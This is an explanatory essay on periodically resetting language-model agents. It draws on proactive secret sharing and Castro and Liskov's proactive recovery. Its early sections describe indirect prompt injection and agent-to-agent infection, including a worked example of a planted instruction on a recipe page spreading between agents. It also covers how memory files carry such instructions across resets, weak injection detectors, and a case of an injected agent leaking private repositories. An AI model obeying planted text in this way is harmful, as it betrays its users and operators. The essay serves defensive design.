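# Resetting language-model agents on a schedule: lessons from proactive recovery and software rejuvenation

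## What an agent carries from one moment to the next, and what a reset can remove

Periodic resetting means restarting a computer or program on a schedule, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. Engineers developed several forms of it in the 1990s for cryptographic systems and long-running servers, to limit how long an intruder could operate or a defect could worsen. Agents built on language models read text from strangers, exchange messages and sometimes follow instructions that none of their operators wrote. Restarting them regularly from a clean state might limit the spread of a harmful instruction from agent to agent. Whether it does depends largely on what the restart clears, because the things that shape an agent's behaviour are stored in several places, and ending a run clears only one of them.

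### Agents, contexts and sessions

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a folder of files, so that it can act over many steps. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on the theft of data from agents' memories, divides each pass through the loop into four stages: the agent retrieves stored material, the model plans, the agent makes a tool call or gives a final answer, and the agent records the step. The loop ends when the agent gives a final answer or reaches the platform's limit on tool calls.

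The context is the text that the model reads at a given step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, write it as a list, I = [p, C, M, H, O], where p is the system prompt (the operator's opening instructions), C the dialogue so far, M the contents of a long-term memory file, H a list of scheduled tasks and O the latest output from a tool. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from an empty conversation to its end. A reset ends the session and starts the agent again from a chosen state. In the simplest case, C and O are lost, p and M are reloaded from storage immediately, and H returns when a timer next wakes the agent.

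### Four places where state lives

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold its general knowledge. An agent's ordinary work does not change them, and neither does closing a session. An attacker who can only supply text cannot change them either. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) explicitly assumes this, and assumes the same of the harness, the program that assembles the model's context and executes its tool calls. Because a reset leaves the weights unchanged, an agent that followed a planted instruction before the reset is just as likely to follow it afterward if it encounters it again.

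Standing instructions are the text that the harness places at the front of every session. Closing a session removes them from the context only until the next session begins. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, they sit in plain-text files that people write. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes versions for a single user, a project team or a whole organisation, whose IT department can distribute one file to every machine. Such a file is a good thing to restart from if only people can edit it, but some agents can edit theirs. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its operating rules and persona in a workspace folder, and both load at the start of each session, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. A user can change these files by asking the agent to update its own persona or memory, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, the guide to a version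 of OpenClaw that runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment).

Closing a session does remove the current conversation from the agent's context. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lists the losses as observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. *Quine* (2026), a design that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, treats the context like a program's working memory, which the computer clears when the program exits. The loss includes useful material, since partial plans and active hypotheses disappear with the context unless the agent has written them down elsewhere (*Externalization in LLM Agents*, 2026). Removing a conversation from the context doesn't always delete it. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session to disk, where it has no effect until an agent opens it.

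A carrier is a stored item outside the conversation that an agent will read again. Common carriers are memory files, task lists, workspace folders and shared documents, and closing a session leaves them all intact. They differ in how reliably their contents return to the agent's context. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate stored text that the harness loads by default from text that enters the context only if the agent searches for it or opens the file. At every start, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it has written for itself, whereas OpenClaw's daily logs mostly enter the context only when a memory tool fetches them. A task list can return with no user present. In the runtime that Xu and colleagues describe, a timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, and the fixed wake-up prompt directs it to carry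 out whatever tasks the list contains.

Carriers can also survive much more drastic steps than closing a session. In NVIDIA's sandbox, the workspace files survive both a restart and a rebuild, because the rebuild command takes a snapshot of the workspace, replaces the container and copies the snapshot back in. Only destroying the sandbox deletes the files, and even then a user who made a backup can restore them. An operator who rebuilds from a fresh software image might therefore assume the machine is clean when it still contains the old notes.

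An agent's stored state may be private or shared with other agents. NVIDIA's setup gives each named agent its own workspace, and an edit in one does not appear in the others. In the design of *Quine*, agents share the file system by default and coordinate through it, so text written by one agent can reach another even if the two have never exchanged a message.

### Prompt injection and infection

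Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model departs from what its user or operator asked for. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions as a user. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves them in a web page, email, document or tool result for an agent to read while doing an innocent task. The method works because the context is a single stream of text, in which the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page take the same form.

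Suppose someone plants an instruction on a recipe website telling any agent that reads it to sign its messages with the word "marmalade" and to ask other agents to do the same. A user sends agent A to find a soup recipe. When A opens the page, the instruction enters its context as part of a tool result, and A starts signing its messages "marmalade". A is now infected, meaning that it follows a planted instruction and may pass it on. If A then asks agent B for a shopping list and adds the request about signatures, B may comply too, even though nobody attacked B directly.

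If the line had reached only A's conversation, resetting A removes it. If A had saved its new signature in a memory file, the next session begins with that signature. Even if the operator wipes the file too, A can pick up the habit again from B or from the recipe page, because resetting A changes neither of them.

Lee and Tiwari named this kind of spread in the title of a 2024 paper, *Prompt Infection*. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats loss of control in groups of agents as an epidemic, with contagion and recovery. Xie and colleagues divide spread through carriers into four stages. An instruction enters (injection), leaves a trace in storage (persistence), returns to the context of a later session (incorporation) and changes what the agent does (activation). The trace may be a summary or a paraphrase, so a search for the original wording can miss it. Because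 the agent writes the trace, the attacker needs no access to storage and can have left long before activation.

### Faults that move from machine to machine

Computer scientists studied a general form of this problem well before language models existed. They use the term Byzantine fault for a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including maliciously. Unlike a crashed machine, which stops, a machine with a Byzantine fault may keep working, answering some neighbours correctly and giving others false answers. An infected agent that does its normal job and also does one other thing fits this description.

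The protocols for secure joint computation that followed the work of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in the 1980s let an adversary corrupt at most a constant fraction of the machines over the whole life of the protocol. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) applied the limit to each round instead. In its model, n machines work in synchronous rounds, all taking a step and exchanging messages before any takes the next step. The adversary has unlimited computing power and t = εn pebbles, where ε is a fixed fraction below 1. At the start of every round it may place the pebbles on any t machines, using everything it has learned so far. It can read and rewrite the memory of a machine under a pebble, and it controls every message the machine sends. When the adversary lifts a pebble, the machine restarts in the next round. The machine erases its working memory, loads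 a fresh copy of its program from read-only storage and receives new random numbers, because an adversary that had read the old ones could predict the machine's later choices.

This is the mobile adversary, which never holds more than t machines at once but may hold all of them over time. Suppose it holds 3 of 30 machines and moves to 3 new ones each round. It has held 12 different machines by the fourth round and all 30 by the tenth, so a protocol that tolerates 10 corrupted machines over its whole life has failed by round four. A smaller ε only postpones the failure, since the adversary can reach every machine in about 1/ε rounds and a service that runs for years will last longer than that. A limit per round avoids this problem because the adversary holds only 3 machines in any round, however long the service runs. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) raised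 the same objection to whole-life limits in the protection of long-lived secrets. Later designs require the number of faults to stay under the limit within a longer period, called the window of vulnerability.

Limiting the adversary in each round helps only if it cannot combine its gains from different rounds. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore have the machines replace their stored data with freshly randomised data and erase the old version, and they say that machines that cannot erase data cannot be protected. Under these rules, the network keeps a database correct and secret, and computes correctly, for any practical running time, provided the adversary controls no more than some constant fraction ε of the machines in each round. The theorems do not give a value for ε.

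Restarting a machine also erases its data in this model, so without a way to restore it, the network would lose everything once every machine had restarted. The machines therefore jointly store each machine's current correct state, in a form that no small group of them can read, and return it after a restart. For untrusted programs supplied by users, the system also keeps a history that no machine can erase. When someone detects a virus, the system rolls the program back, and each further detection rolls it back one round further, but never past the program's start.

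Three of the paper's conditions matter most for agents. The first is that cleaning keeps pace with infection. Otherwise, the paper acknowledges, the virus ends up everywhere and the case is hopeless. In support, the paper cites a modelling study by Kephart and White, in which the infected share of a network grew exponentially and then levelled off. This is weak support, because the share may level off far above the fraction that a protocol can tolerate. The other two conditions make up the trusted base, the parts that a recovery relies on and that the attacker cannot change: a read-only copy of the program and a restart mechanism that always works. An agent that restarts from a workspace it can edit has no equivalent of the read-only copy.

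The third condition concerns messages. Ostrovsky and Yung's defence requires constant traffic, but they say the messages cannot spread the virus because their special form guarantees they are free of it. Agents, however, send each other ordinary prose, which is what infects them. Of the three conditions, this seems the hardest to recreate without giving up the flexibility that makes groups of agents useful.

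### Restarting on detection and restarting by the clock

In the 1991 model, a machine restarts when an auditing program or a diligent system manager notices the virus. The paper doesn't cover how they notice it, and the adversary effectively chooses which machines restart, since a machine stays infected indefinitely if the adversary never lifts its pebble. Resetting on detection spares healthy machines and wastes little work, but it works only when the detector catches the infection. Detectors for agents look poor so far. When Xie and colleagues ran four openly available injection filters on their test attacks, the best flagged 14.8% of them on arrival.

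Scheduled resets need no detector because every agent restarts once per reset period T, whether or not anything seems wrong. If the reset removes the infection, no single infection lasts longer than T, and one that arrives at a random moment lasts T/2 on average, or 12 hours with daily resets. However, healthy agents lose their working state as often as infected ones. Limiting how long each infection lasts also does not limit the number of infected agents, which depends on how many others each one infects before its own reset.

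Some agents already reset on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, the assistant starts a new session at 4 a.m. each day by default. Operators can instead have it reset after a period without user activity. Scheduled wake-ups do not count as activity, so they cannot keep an old conversation going indefinitely. Kimi's *Memory loss & context*, the help page for a hosted version of the assistant, explains the daily reset as a way to stop overlong conversations from degrading the answers, not as a security measure. It advises users to have the agent save to memory anything they want to keep, because memory persists across resets. A planted instruction will also persist if it gets the agent to save it to memory.

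## Proactive secret sharing: making stolen pieces useless

Ostrovsky and Yung showed that a network can withstand a mobile adversary if its machines keep re-randomising what they store. The simplest thing to protect this way is a single number, such as the private key a company uses to sign its software. If only one server holds the key, a disk failure can destroy it, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal. Secret sharing splits the key into pieces held by different machines. Proactive secret sharing also replaces the pieces on a schedule, so that pieces stolen in different periods cannot be combined to recover the key.

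### Splitting a secret among several holders

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k + 1 of them determine it and any k reveal nothing. A dealer chooses a polynomial of degree k whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Holder i receives the polynomial's value at x = i. When k is 1, the polynomial is a straight line, so any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single share is consistent with every possible secret.

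The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Modulo 17, for example, 23 becomes 6. Suppose the prime is 17, the secret is 7, and any two of three holders can recover it. The dealer picks the slope 3 at random, so f(x) = 7 + 3x, and gives the holders f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0, by doubling share 1 and subtracting share 2, since 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that f(1) = 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, the share gives holder 1 no information about the secret, however much computing power the holder has.

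This protection fails against a patient intruder. Someone who reads 10 from holder 1 in January and 13 from holder 2 in June can compute the secret without having been in both machines at once. Shamir saw the problem and suggested drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term from time to time, because an intruder can combine only shares from the same polynomial. He did not explain who would draw it. A dealer who knew the secret and came back every week would be the single point of failure that sharing is supposed to remove.

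### Renewing the shares without a dealer

Herzberg and colleagues have the holders refresh the shares themselves, using a simplified version of a protocol by Ostrovsky and Yung. They divide time into periods, such as a day or a week, and each period begins with an update phase. Every holder picks a random polynomial of degree k with constant term zero and privately sends each other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's number. Each holder then adds the values it received, and the one it computed for itself, to its old share, and erases everything except the new share.

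In the example, suppose holder 1 picks 2x, holder 2 picks 4x and holder 3 picks 16x. The three add up to 22x, which is 5x modulo 17.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Piece from holder 1 (2x) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Piece from holder 2 (4x) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Piece from holder 3 (16x) | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| New share | 15 | 6 | 14 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 8x, whose constant term is still 7 because everything the holders added was zero at x = 0. New shares 1 and 2 give 2 × 15 − 6 = 24, which is 7 mod 17. A thief who combines old share 1 with new share 2 gets 2 × 10 − 6 = 14, which is wrong. The thief cannot correct the error, because for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one update slope would have produced the pair 10 and 6.

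Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. Renewing the shares every week reduces the time an intruder has to break into k + 1 machines from five years to one week.

Renewing the shares does not remove an intruder, however. One who stays in holder 1 receives holder 1's new share every week. Besides renewing shares on a schedule, Herzberg and colleagues therefore assume that administrators can remove an intruder, for instance by a reboot, and do so as soon as they detect one.

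### Why a machine corrupted during renewal counts in both periods

The scheme tolerates at most k corrupted machines per period, and k must be below n/2 so that k + 1 honest machines always remain. With three machines, the limit is one. A machine corrupted during an update phase counts towards the limits for both the preceding and following periods.

In the example, an intruder reads the old share 13 from holder 2 and leaves. It then breaks into holder 1 and is there when the renewal runs, so it sees that holder 1's three pieces add up to 5. The combined update is a line through zero, and one value determines such a line, so the intruder knows the update was 5x. Holder 2's share must have grown by 10, from 13 to 6. With holder 1's new share, 15, the intruder computes 2 × 15 − 6 and gets the secret.

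The intruder was never in two machines at once, but under the counting rule it held both holder 1 and holder 2 in the earlier period. That exceeds the limit, so the guarantee does not apply. *On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov and Nikova, 2005) uses this attack to show that the scheme and several of its successors fail if a machine held during a renewal counts in only one period. The attack works even if the intruder only reads and never makes a machine misbehave. In practice, the limit has to hold from the start of one renewal to the end of the next, which is somewhat longer than the nominal period.

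### Checking one another's dealings

A corrupted holder can also try to damage the secret. If holder 2 dealt 1 + 4x instead of 4x, the shared secret would change from 7 to 8. If it sent values that did not all lie on one line, different pairs of holders would recover different secrets.

Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with Feldman's method, in which each dealer publishes its coefficients in a disguised form. Everyone knows a large prime p and a base number g. The dealer broadcasts g raised to the power of each coefficient, modulo p. Anyone can calculate such a power, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent from the result.

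A small example uses p = 103 and g = 64, whose powers repeat every 17 steps. Holder 2, dealing 4x, broadcasts 64⁴, which is 61 modulo 103, and privately sends holder 3 the value 12. Holder 3 calculates 64¹² and 61³, which both equal 72 modulo 103, so the value is good. Had it received 11, the first number would have been 14, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. A dealing of 1 + 4x also fails, because the test assumes the constant term is zero. Anyone could find the 4 by trial here, so real systems use primes with hundreds of digits. Feldman's method publishes g raised to the power of the secret, which leaks partial information. Herzberg and colleagues point to a variant by Pedersen that avoids the leak.

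A recipient who reports a wrong private value may be lying, and the other holders can't see the value to check. The accused dealer therefore publishes the disputed value and the random numbers it used to encrypt it. The other holders can then repeat the encryption, compare the result with the ciphertext the dealer broadcast earlier, and run the power test themselves. The honest holders all add the cheater to the same list and alert the administrators. If the cheater was the dealer, they also leave its polynomial out of the sum.

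Renewal reliably detects incorrect dealings because a correct dealing must satisfy an equation. Agents that exchange prose have no comparable equation for telling a legitimate request from a planted one.

### Rebuilding a lost share without revealing it

A reboot may wipe a holder's share, and an intruder may alter one undetected. If nobody repaired the damage, an intruder could ruin one share after another until too few were left to recover the secret. Each holder therefore stores g raised to the power of every holder's current share. In the update phase, the holders broadcast these values with signatures and accept the majority's version as correct. A holder whose own value differs from the majority's needs a new share.

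In the scheme, two healthy holders disguise their shares with random polynomials that are zero at the damaged holder's number, then send them to the damaged holder. If they sent the shares undisguised, the damaged holder could calculate the secret.

Suppose holder 3 has lost its new share, 14. Holder 1 picks 2(x − 3) and holder 2 picks 5(x − 3), and they exchange values. The two polynomials add up to 7(x − 3), which, modulo 17, is 3 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 2. Holder 1 sends 15 + 3 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17, and holder 2 sends 6 + 10 = 16. Holder 3 draws the line through these two points and recovers its share, 14, at x = 3. The same line gives 3 at x = 0, not 7, so the secret stays hidden.

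### What the guarantee rests on

Erasure is the assumption that most easily fails unnoticed. If holder 2 keeps the old share 13 in a forgotten backup, an intruder who read 10 from holder 1 during the same period can find the backup years later and recover the secret, 7. Canetti, Eiger and colleagues (2008), in *How to Protect Yourself without Perfect Shredding*, observe that perfect erasure is hard to achieve. They store secrets in a redundant form that takes more storage but becomes useless if a machine erases even a small part of it. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, report that ordinary computers cannot do without erasure altogether. They construct a scheme that needs no erasure, but its holders must have quantum computers.

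The limit of k compromised machines per period is an assumption about how fast intruders work, and no protocol can enforce it. If all the machines holding shares run the same flawed software, one exploit may compromise them all within hours. *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) treats the threshold as a judgement that operators may need to revise, for example after someone finds a new vulnerability in Windows. Its scheme lets them change the threshold and move the shares to a different group of machines.

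The third requirement is communication that survives a break-in. Herzberg and colleagues assume a common clock and a broadcast channel that an intruder can listen to and add messages to but cannot block. An intruder who copies a machine's private key can impersonate it even after leaving, so each machine creates a new key pair in every update phase and signs the new public key with the old private key. If the intruder uses the stolen key to announce a public key of its own, the other machines receive two validly signed announcements in one machine's name, which publicly proves the break-in and triggers a reboot. Administrators then have to install the rebooted machine's new public key on all the others.

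Schultz objects that earlier schemes treat a machine's other secrets as if intruders never obtained them, and that a recovered machine with new keys is really a new machine. This seems slightly unfair to Herzberg and colleagues, who do renew the keys. But their method depends on a shared clock and an unblockable channel, which the internet doesn't provide.

*APSS*, published by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse in 2005, removed the need for a clock. Its protocol works in an asynchronous system, where messages may take arbitrarily long, so an attacker cannot break it merely by slowing the network down. Because no machine can tell whether another is slow or corrupted and silent, the protocol tolerates corruption of fewer than a third of the machines, whereas Herzberg and colleagues allow just under half. The shares also grow exponentially with the number of machines. Schultz quotes measurements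 of one implementation, in which a renewal took 47 kilobytes of traffic to tolerate one corrupted machine, 3.4 megabytes for two and 220 megabytes for three. By an estimate he cites, a realistic system has to tolerate at least six. His own protocol also works without a clock, but its traffic grows far more slowly, with the fourth power of the number of machines.

Splitting a key into shares gives limited protection if the shares have to be combined whenever the key is used. Shamir's own example was a cheque-signing device that rebuilt the company's key from three executives' cards and then destroyed it, so the whole key briefly existed in one place. In 2014 Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, gave an efficient way to calculate with shares without reassembling the secret. They arrange the calculation in layers of additions and multiplications.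 After each layer, the machines renew their shares and give restarted machines the shares they need to continue. Renewal takes a constant amount of communication per secret on average, whereas in the 1995 scheme the amount grows with the square of the number of machines. The protocol tolerates the corruption of just under a third of the machines between renewals, or just under half if the users accept a tiny chance of error.

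Baron and colleagues leave open which machines to restart. They mention choosing at random, but note that this rules out a perfect guarantee because there is a small chance of picking the same machines every time. They add that many fast protocols prepare random numbers in bulk, and that a mobile adversary could collect this stock unless the machines keep renewing it. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for guarding keys, accepts the extra work of renewal. Each piece of prepared material authorises one operation, and the members renew the unused pieces on a schedule.

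### Renewing what an agent holds

Agents also hold secrets called credentials, which are keys or tokens that show a service they have permission to act. Many are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has a copy, on any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. An infected agent can send such a key to an attacker, who can keep using it even after a reset has completely removed the infection.

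For most credentials, replacement is simpler than secret sharing, since an operator can ask a service for a new token and cancel the old one. Herzberg and colleagues regard replacing the secret as the natural defence and reserve share renewal for secrets that have to stay the same, such as a certification authority's key. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, credential renewal creates a new key pair, revokes the old credential and ends all active sessions, while the agent keeps its identity. Share renewal suits a signing key that many agents rely on. Several servers could hold shares of the key and use them to sign on request.

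Other designs try to keep the credential out of the agent's reach. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a wallet that runs as a separate process and never hands over the raw credential, because long-lived tokens give an injected prompt more opportunity to steal them. Ganesan puts the keys in secure hardware, outside the process that runs the model, and has credentials for cloud agents expire after one task. Nobody has fully implemented this design yet. Protecting the key stops an attacker from acting without the agent, but Ganesan acknowledges that an agent under the attacker's influence can still request any action its permissions allow.

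The order of events therefore matters, as it does when a machine is corrupted during renewal. If an operator issues a new credential while the planted instruction is still in the agent's context or in a memory file, the infected agent receives the new credential. The operator has to clear the agent first, then cancel the old credential and issue the next one. If a carrier survives the reset, the agent that receives the new credential may be infected again within minutes.

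Splitting a key among agents could also restrain an agent that is already infected. If three agents each held one share of a payment key and any payment required two shares, one infected agent could not pay anyone by itself. It could still write to a second agent and persuade it to help.

Renewal works on shares and credentials because an old one loses its value once it is replaced, but it can't undo a leak of other information. Early in 2026, the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the exposed data included thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. The operators could reissue every key, but they could not make the messages private again. In July 2026, an intruder reached both credentials and internal datasets at Hugging Face,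 which hosts AI models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). There too, renewal could help only with the credentials.

Replacing credentials cannot undo completed actions either. Ganesan describes a case from 2025 in which a malicious entry in a public issue tracker led an agent to read private code repositories and publish their contents. Revoking the agent's token afterwards would have protected only what it had not yet copied. He also lists Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into the packages those developers maintained. Cancelling a stolen token stops the worm from publishing with it again, but the packages it has already altered remain infected until somebody finds and removes them.

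## Recovering replicas before anyone knows they are faulty

Secret sharing protects a number that stays the same, but most services hold data that changes as they handle requests, such as the files on a file server, and they must keep answering requests during an attack. The usual protection is replication, in which several machines (replicas) run the same service so that the healthy ones can outvote a corrupted one. Replication alone has the same weakness as a shared key whose shares never change, because an intruder who takes over one replica a year will eventually control too many. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, addressed this by restarting and repairing every replica on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects it is faulty. Their journal article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), describes the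 method in more detail.

### How 3f + 1 replicas outvote f faulty ones

Suppose a service has n replicas and must survive f faulty ones. All replicas start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order, so the healthy ones give identical answers. A client accepts an answer once f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be healthy. The service has to proceed after hearing from n − f replicas, since the other f may never respond. If one group of n − f replicas stores a new value and a client later reads from another group of n − f, the two groups share at least n − 2f members. Up to f of those may be faulty, so as few as n − 3f healthy replicas in the second group may have the new value. Guaranteeing at least one requires n to be at least 3f + 1. For one fault, that means four replicas, so that any two groups of three share at least two members and at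 least one of those is healthy. If there were only three replicas, two groups of two might share only a faulty member, and the client might never see the new value.

The replicas also need to agree on the order of requests. One of them, the primary, gives each request a sequence number, and the replicas exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they all have the same request under that number. If the primary misbehaves, the others make the next replica in a fixed rotation the primary. At regular intervals (every 128 requests in the tests), each replica announces a digest of its data, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data did. Once 2f + 1 replicas have announced the same digest, they have a stable checkpoint and can discard their logs of earlier requests.

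### The steps of a recovery

A corrupted replica can keep answering correctly until the attacker holds enough others, so recovery has to run on a timer, and most of the replicas that restart are healthy. In Ostrovsky and Yung's model, a restarting machine erases its memory and gets its data back from the others. If a healthy replica did that here, it would be useless until it had rebuilt its data and would count as one more fault, bringing the total to f + 1 if f replicas were already corrupted. A recovering replica therefore keeps its data and continues to process requests, while the protocol limits the damage it can do if its data is corrupt.

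Suppose the replicas are A, B, C and D, and it is A's turn. A watchdog timer, a hardware clock, interrupts A and hands control to a small program called the recovery monitor. If A is the primary, A first tells the others to choose a new one, so that clients don't have to wait for a timeout. The monitor saves A's log and data to disk, reboots the machine and restarts the service from the saved data. The reboot clears any program that an intruder left running, as long as the code that loads afterwards is genuine. The monitor checks this by comparing the code's digest with one stored in read-only memory. If they differ, it can fetch a good copy of the code from the other replicas. Operators can instead keep all the code on a write-protected disk.

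A's software is now clean, but an intruder may have copied the secret keys that A uses to verify messages from the other replicas. With those keys, the intruder could impersonate B, C or D and sabotage the rest of the recovery. A therefore discards the keys it shares with clients and sends the other replicas new keys for their messages to A. A's security chip signs the message containing the new keys and adds a counter that only increases, so an attacker can't pass off an old message as a new one.

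A's log may also contain false entries, including entries for requests far in the future. To find a sensible upper limit on sequence numbers, A asks the other replicas for the numbers of their last checkpoint and of the last request they prepared. A replica has prepared a request once it has confirmed the request's number with enough other replicas. A then looks for a reported checkpoint number for which at least 2f replicas, not counting the one that reported it, gave an equal or lower checkpoint number, and at least f, again not counting that one, prepared a request with that number or a higher one.

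Suppose B and C report checkpoint 1,280, D reports 1,152, and all three have prepared requests up to about 1,300. A accepts B's checkpoint number because C and D reported checkpoints no higher and C has prepared a request beyond it. A then adds the length of the log, 256 in the tests, and discards every entry above 1,536. A faulty replica couldn't raise this limit far by reporting an enormous checkpoint number, because no healthy replica would have prepared a request that high.

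A next sends the others a recovery request signed by the security chip. They ignore it if it is a copy of an old request or if A has recovered recently, since an attacker could keep them busy with repeated recoveries. Otherwise, they process it like any client request and give it a sequence number, say 1,420. When they execute it, each of them also issues new keys for the messages it receives, because the intruder may have copied the old keys A used to send them messages. From then on, they will not accept a forged message numbered above 1,664, which is the last checkpoint number before the request (1,408) plus the length of the log. The recovery point is the higher of the two limits, 1,536 and 1,664.

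A also compares its data with the data on the other replicas. Each replica arranges its data as a tree whose leaves are 4-kilobyte pages. Each page has a digest, and each branch has a digest computed from the digests below it. A obtains the top digest from f + 1 replicas that agree on it, follows the branches where its own digests differ, and fetches only the pages that are out of date or corrupt. This is faster than copying everything and puts less load on the machines still serving clients. A can fetch a page from a single replica, even an untrustworthy one, because it already has the digest that the page must match.

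Replica A has recovered once it has a stable checkpoint at or beyond the recovery point. By then, any false message that A sent while corrupted, or that someone forged in its name, concerns requests that the correct data already covers. If clients are idle and the sequence numbers aren't advancing, the primary issues empty requests until the numbers reach the recovery point.

### How long an attacker has

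The guarantee holds if no more than f replicas fail within any window of vulnerability, whose length is

Tv = 2Tk + Tr

Tk is the longest time a healthy machine goes without changing its keys. Tr is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery.

The key changes matter because replicas act on sets of matching messages. Suppose f is 1 and a replica needs three matching messages before it acts. B is corrupted, sends a false message on Monday, and then recovers. C is corrupted on Wednesday and sends a matching one. No more than one replica was faulty at a time, but a replica that kept both messages would have two false ones in a set that can safely contain only one. So whenever a replica changes its keys, it drops the messages that don't yet belong to a complete set. The messages in a set would then span at most Tk, but during a change of primary a replica may accept a message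 that it can't check itself if f + 1 others vouch for it, so Castro and Liskov allow 2Tk. A replica that was faulty at some point in that span must have failed during it or at most Tr before it, and adding the two periods gives the formula.

The operator chooses the period of the watchdog timer, Tw, by a second formula:

Tw = 4 × s × Rn

Rn is the time a healthy replica needs to recover under normal load, and s is a safety factor, slightly above 1, for busy periods. The factor of 4 is there because at most f replicas recover at a time, so 3f + 1 replicas need four turns. If more than f rebooted together, too few would remain to answer clients, and the service would stop even without an attack. A replica should finish one recovery before starting the next, so the period has to be at least this long.

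In practice, the watchdog period makes up most of the window. If an intruder takes over a replica just as one recovery ends, the replica remains corrupted until its next recovery ends, about one watchdog period later. The minimum window depends mainly on how quickly a replica can recover.

### What the recoveries cost

Castro and Liskov tested a replicated file system on four machines with 600 MHz processors. A standard benchmark copied, read and compiled a large collection of source code, in one version with a 205-megabyte file system and in another with a 1-gigabyte one. Keys changed every 15 seconds. They simulated each reboot by pausing the replica for 30 seconds, or for one second in an extra test that assumed a specially configured machine.

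| File system and reboot time | Longest recovery | Watchdog period | Window of vulnerability | Slowdown from recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB, 30 s | 42.59 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
| 1 GB, 30 s | 143.68 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |
| 205 MB, 1 s | 13.3 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |

The formula gives a window of four minutes for the smaller file system. Four recoveries of 42.59 seconds take 170 seconds, which the researchers rounded up to a watchdog period of 210 seconds, and two key periods add 30 seconds.

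Rebooting took most of the recovery time for the smaller file system. For the larger one, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds, because the replica had to compute digests for a gigabyte of data. The larger system slowed down less, partly because its replicas restarted less often. One restarted every two and a half minutes on average, compared with every 15 seconds in the test with the one-second reboot.

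The slowdowns are relative to the replicated system running without recoveries. With recoveries every 3.5 minutes, the smaller benchmark took 443.5 seconds, about a third longer than the 332 seconds it took on the unreplicated Linux file server. Replication itself accounts for somewhat less than half of that difference.

These results support the claim that frequent recovery is practical, but the tests ran without an attacker, and the machines had only slightly outdated data to repair. In a separate test, a replica fetched data at about 5 megabytes per second. At that rate, replacing a gigabyte that an intruder had corrupted would take more than three minutes for the transfer alone. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that the short windows apply under normal load and when the attacker has not corrupted the stored data. They also suggest keeping a write-protected copy and refreshing it daily, so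 that a recovering replica would have to check only the pages that had changed since the last refresh.

### What the recovery has to trust

The trusted base consists of the watchdog timer, the security chip and a small amount of read-only memory. The timer must go off on schedule even if an intruder controls everything else on the machine. The chip holds the replica's private key and signs messages without revealing it, so an intruder can use the key while in control but cannot copy it. The read-only memory holds the recovery monitor and the other replicas' public keys. Castro and Liskov assume that the attacker cannot physically touch the machines. If that assumption fails, administrators have to carry out the recoveries.

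Castro and Liskov require less than earlier schemes, which assumed that an attacker could not modify any of the program. Most also assumed that machines could still recognise one another's messages after a break-in. Castro and Liskov need only a small monitor that the attacker cannot change, and they use the chip to set up new keys after each recovery. In their experiments they simulated the chip, the read-only memory and the timer in software, so they did not test how well real hardware resists an intruder. In 2000 they noted that some available timers could be reset without physical access to the machine, and proposed preventing this with a switch on the circuit board.

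Recovery also depends on the other replicas as a group, because a recovering replica accepts a digest when f + 1 replicas agree on it. If an attacker controlled f + 1 replicas at once, those replicas could agree on a false digest. A healthy replica would then replace its good data with theirs during its own recovery, so recovery could spread damage instead of repairing it.

### What frequent recovery cannot prevent

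Scheduled recovery helps only against attacks that take longer than the window of vulnerability. If an attacker can break into f + 1 replicas within four minutes, restarting them every three and a half minutes won't protect the service. For the same reason, Castro and Liskov expect the method to help with defects that build up slowly, such as memory leaks, and with errors that affect replicas at different times.

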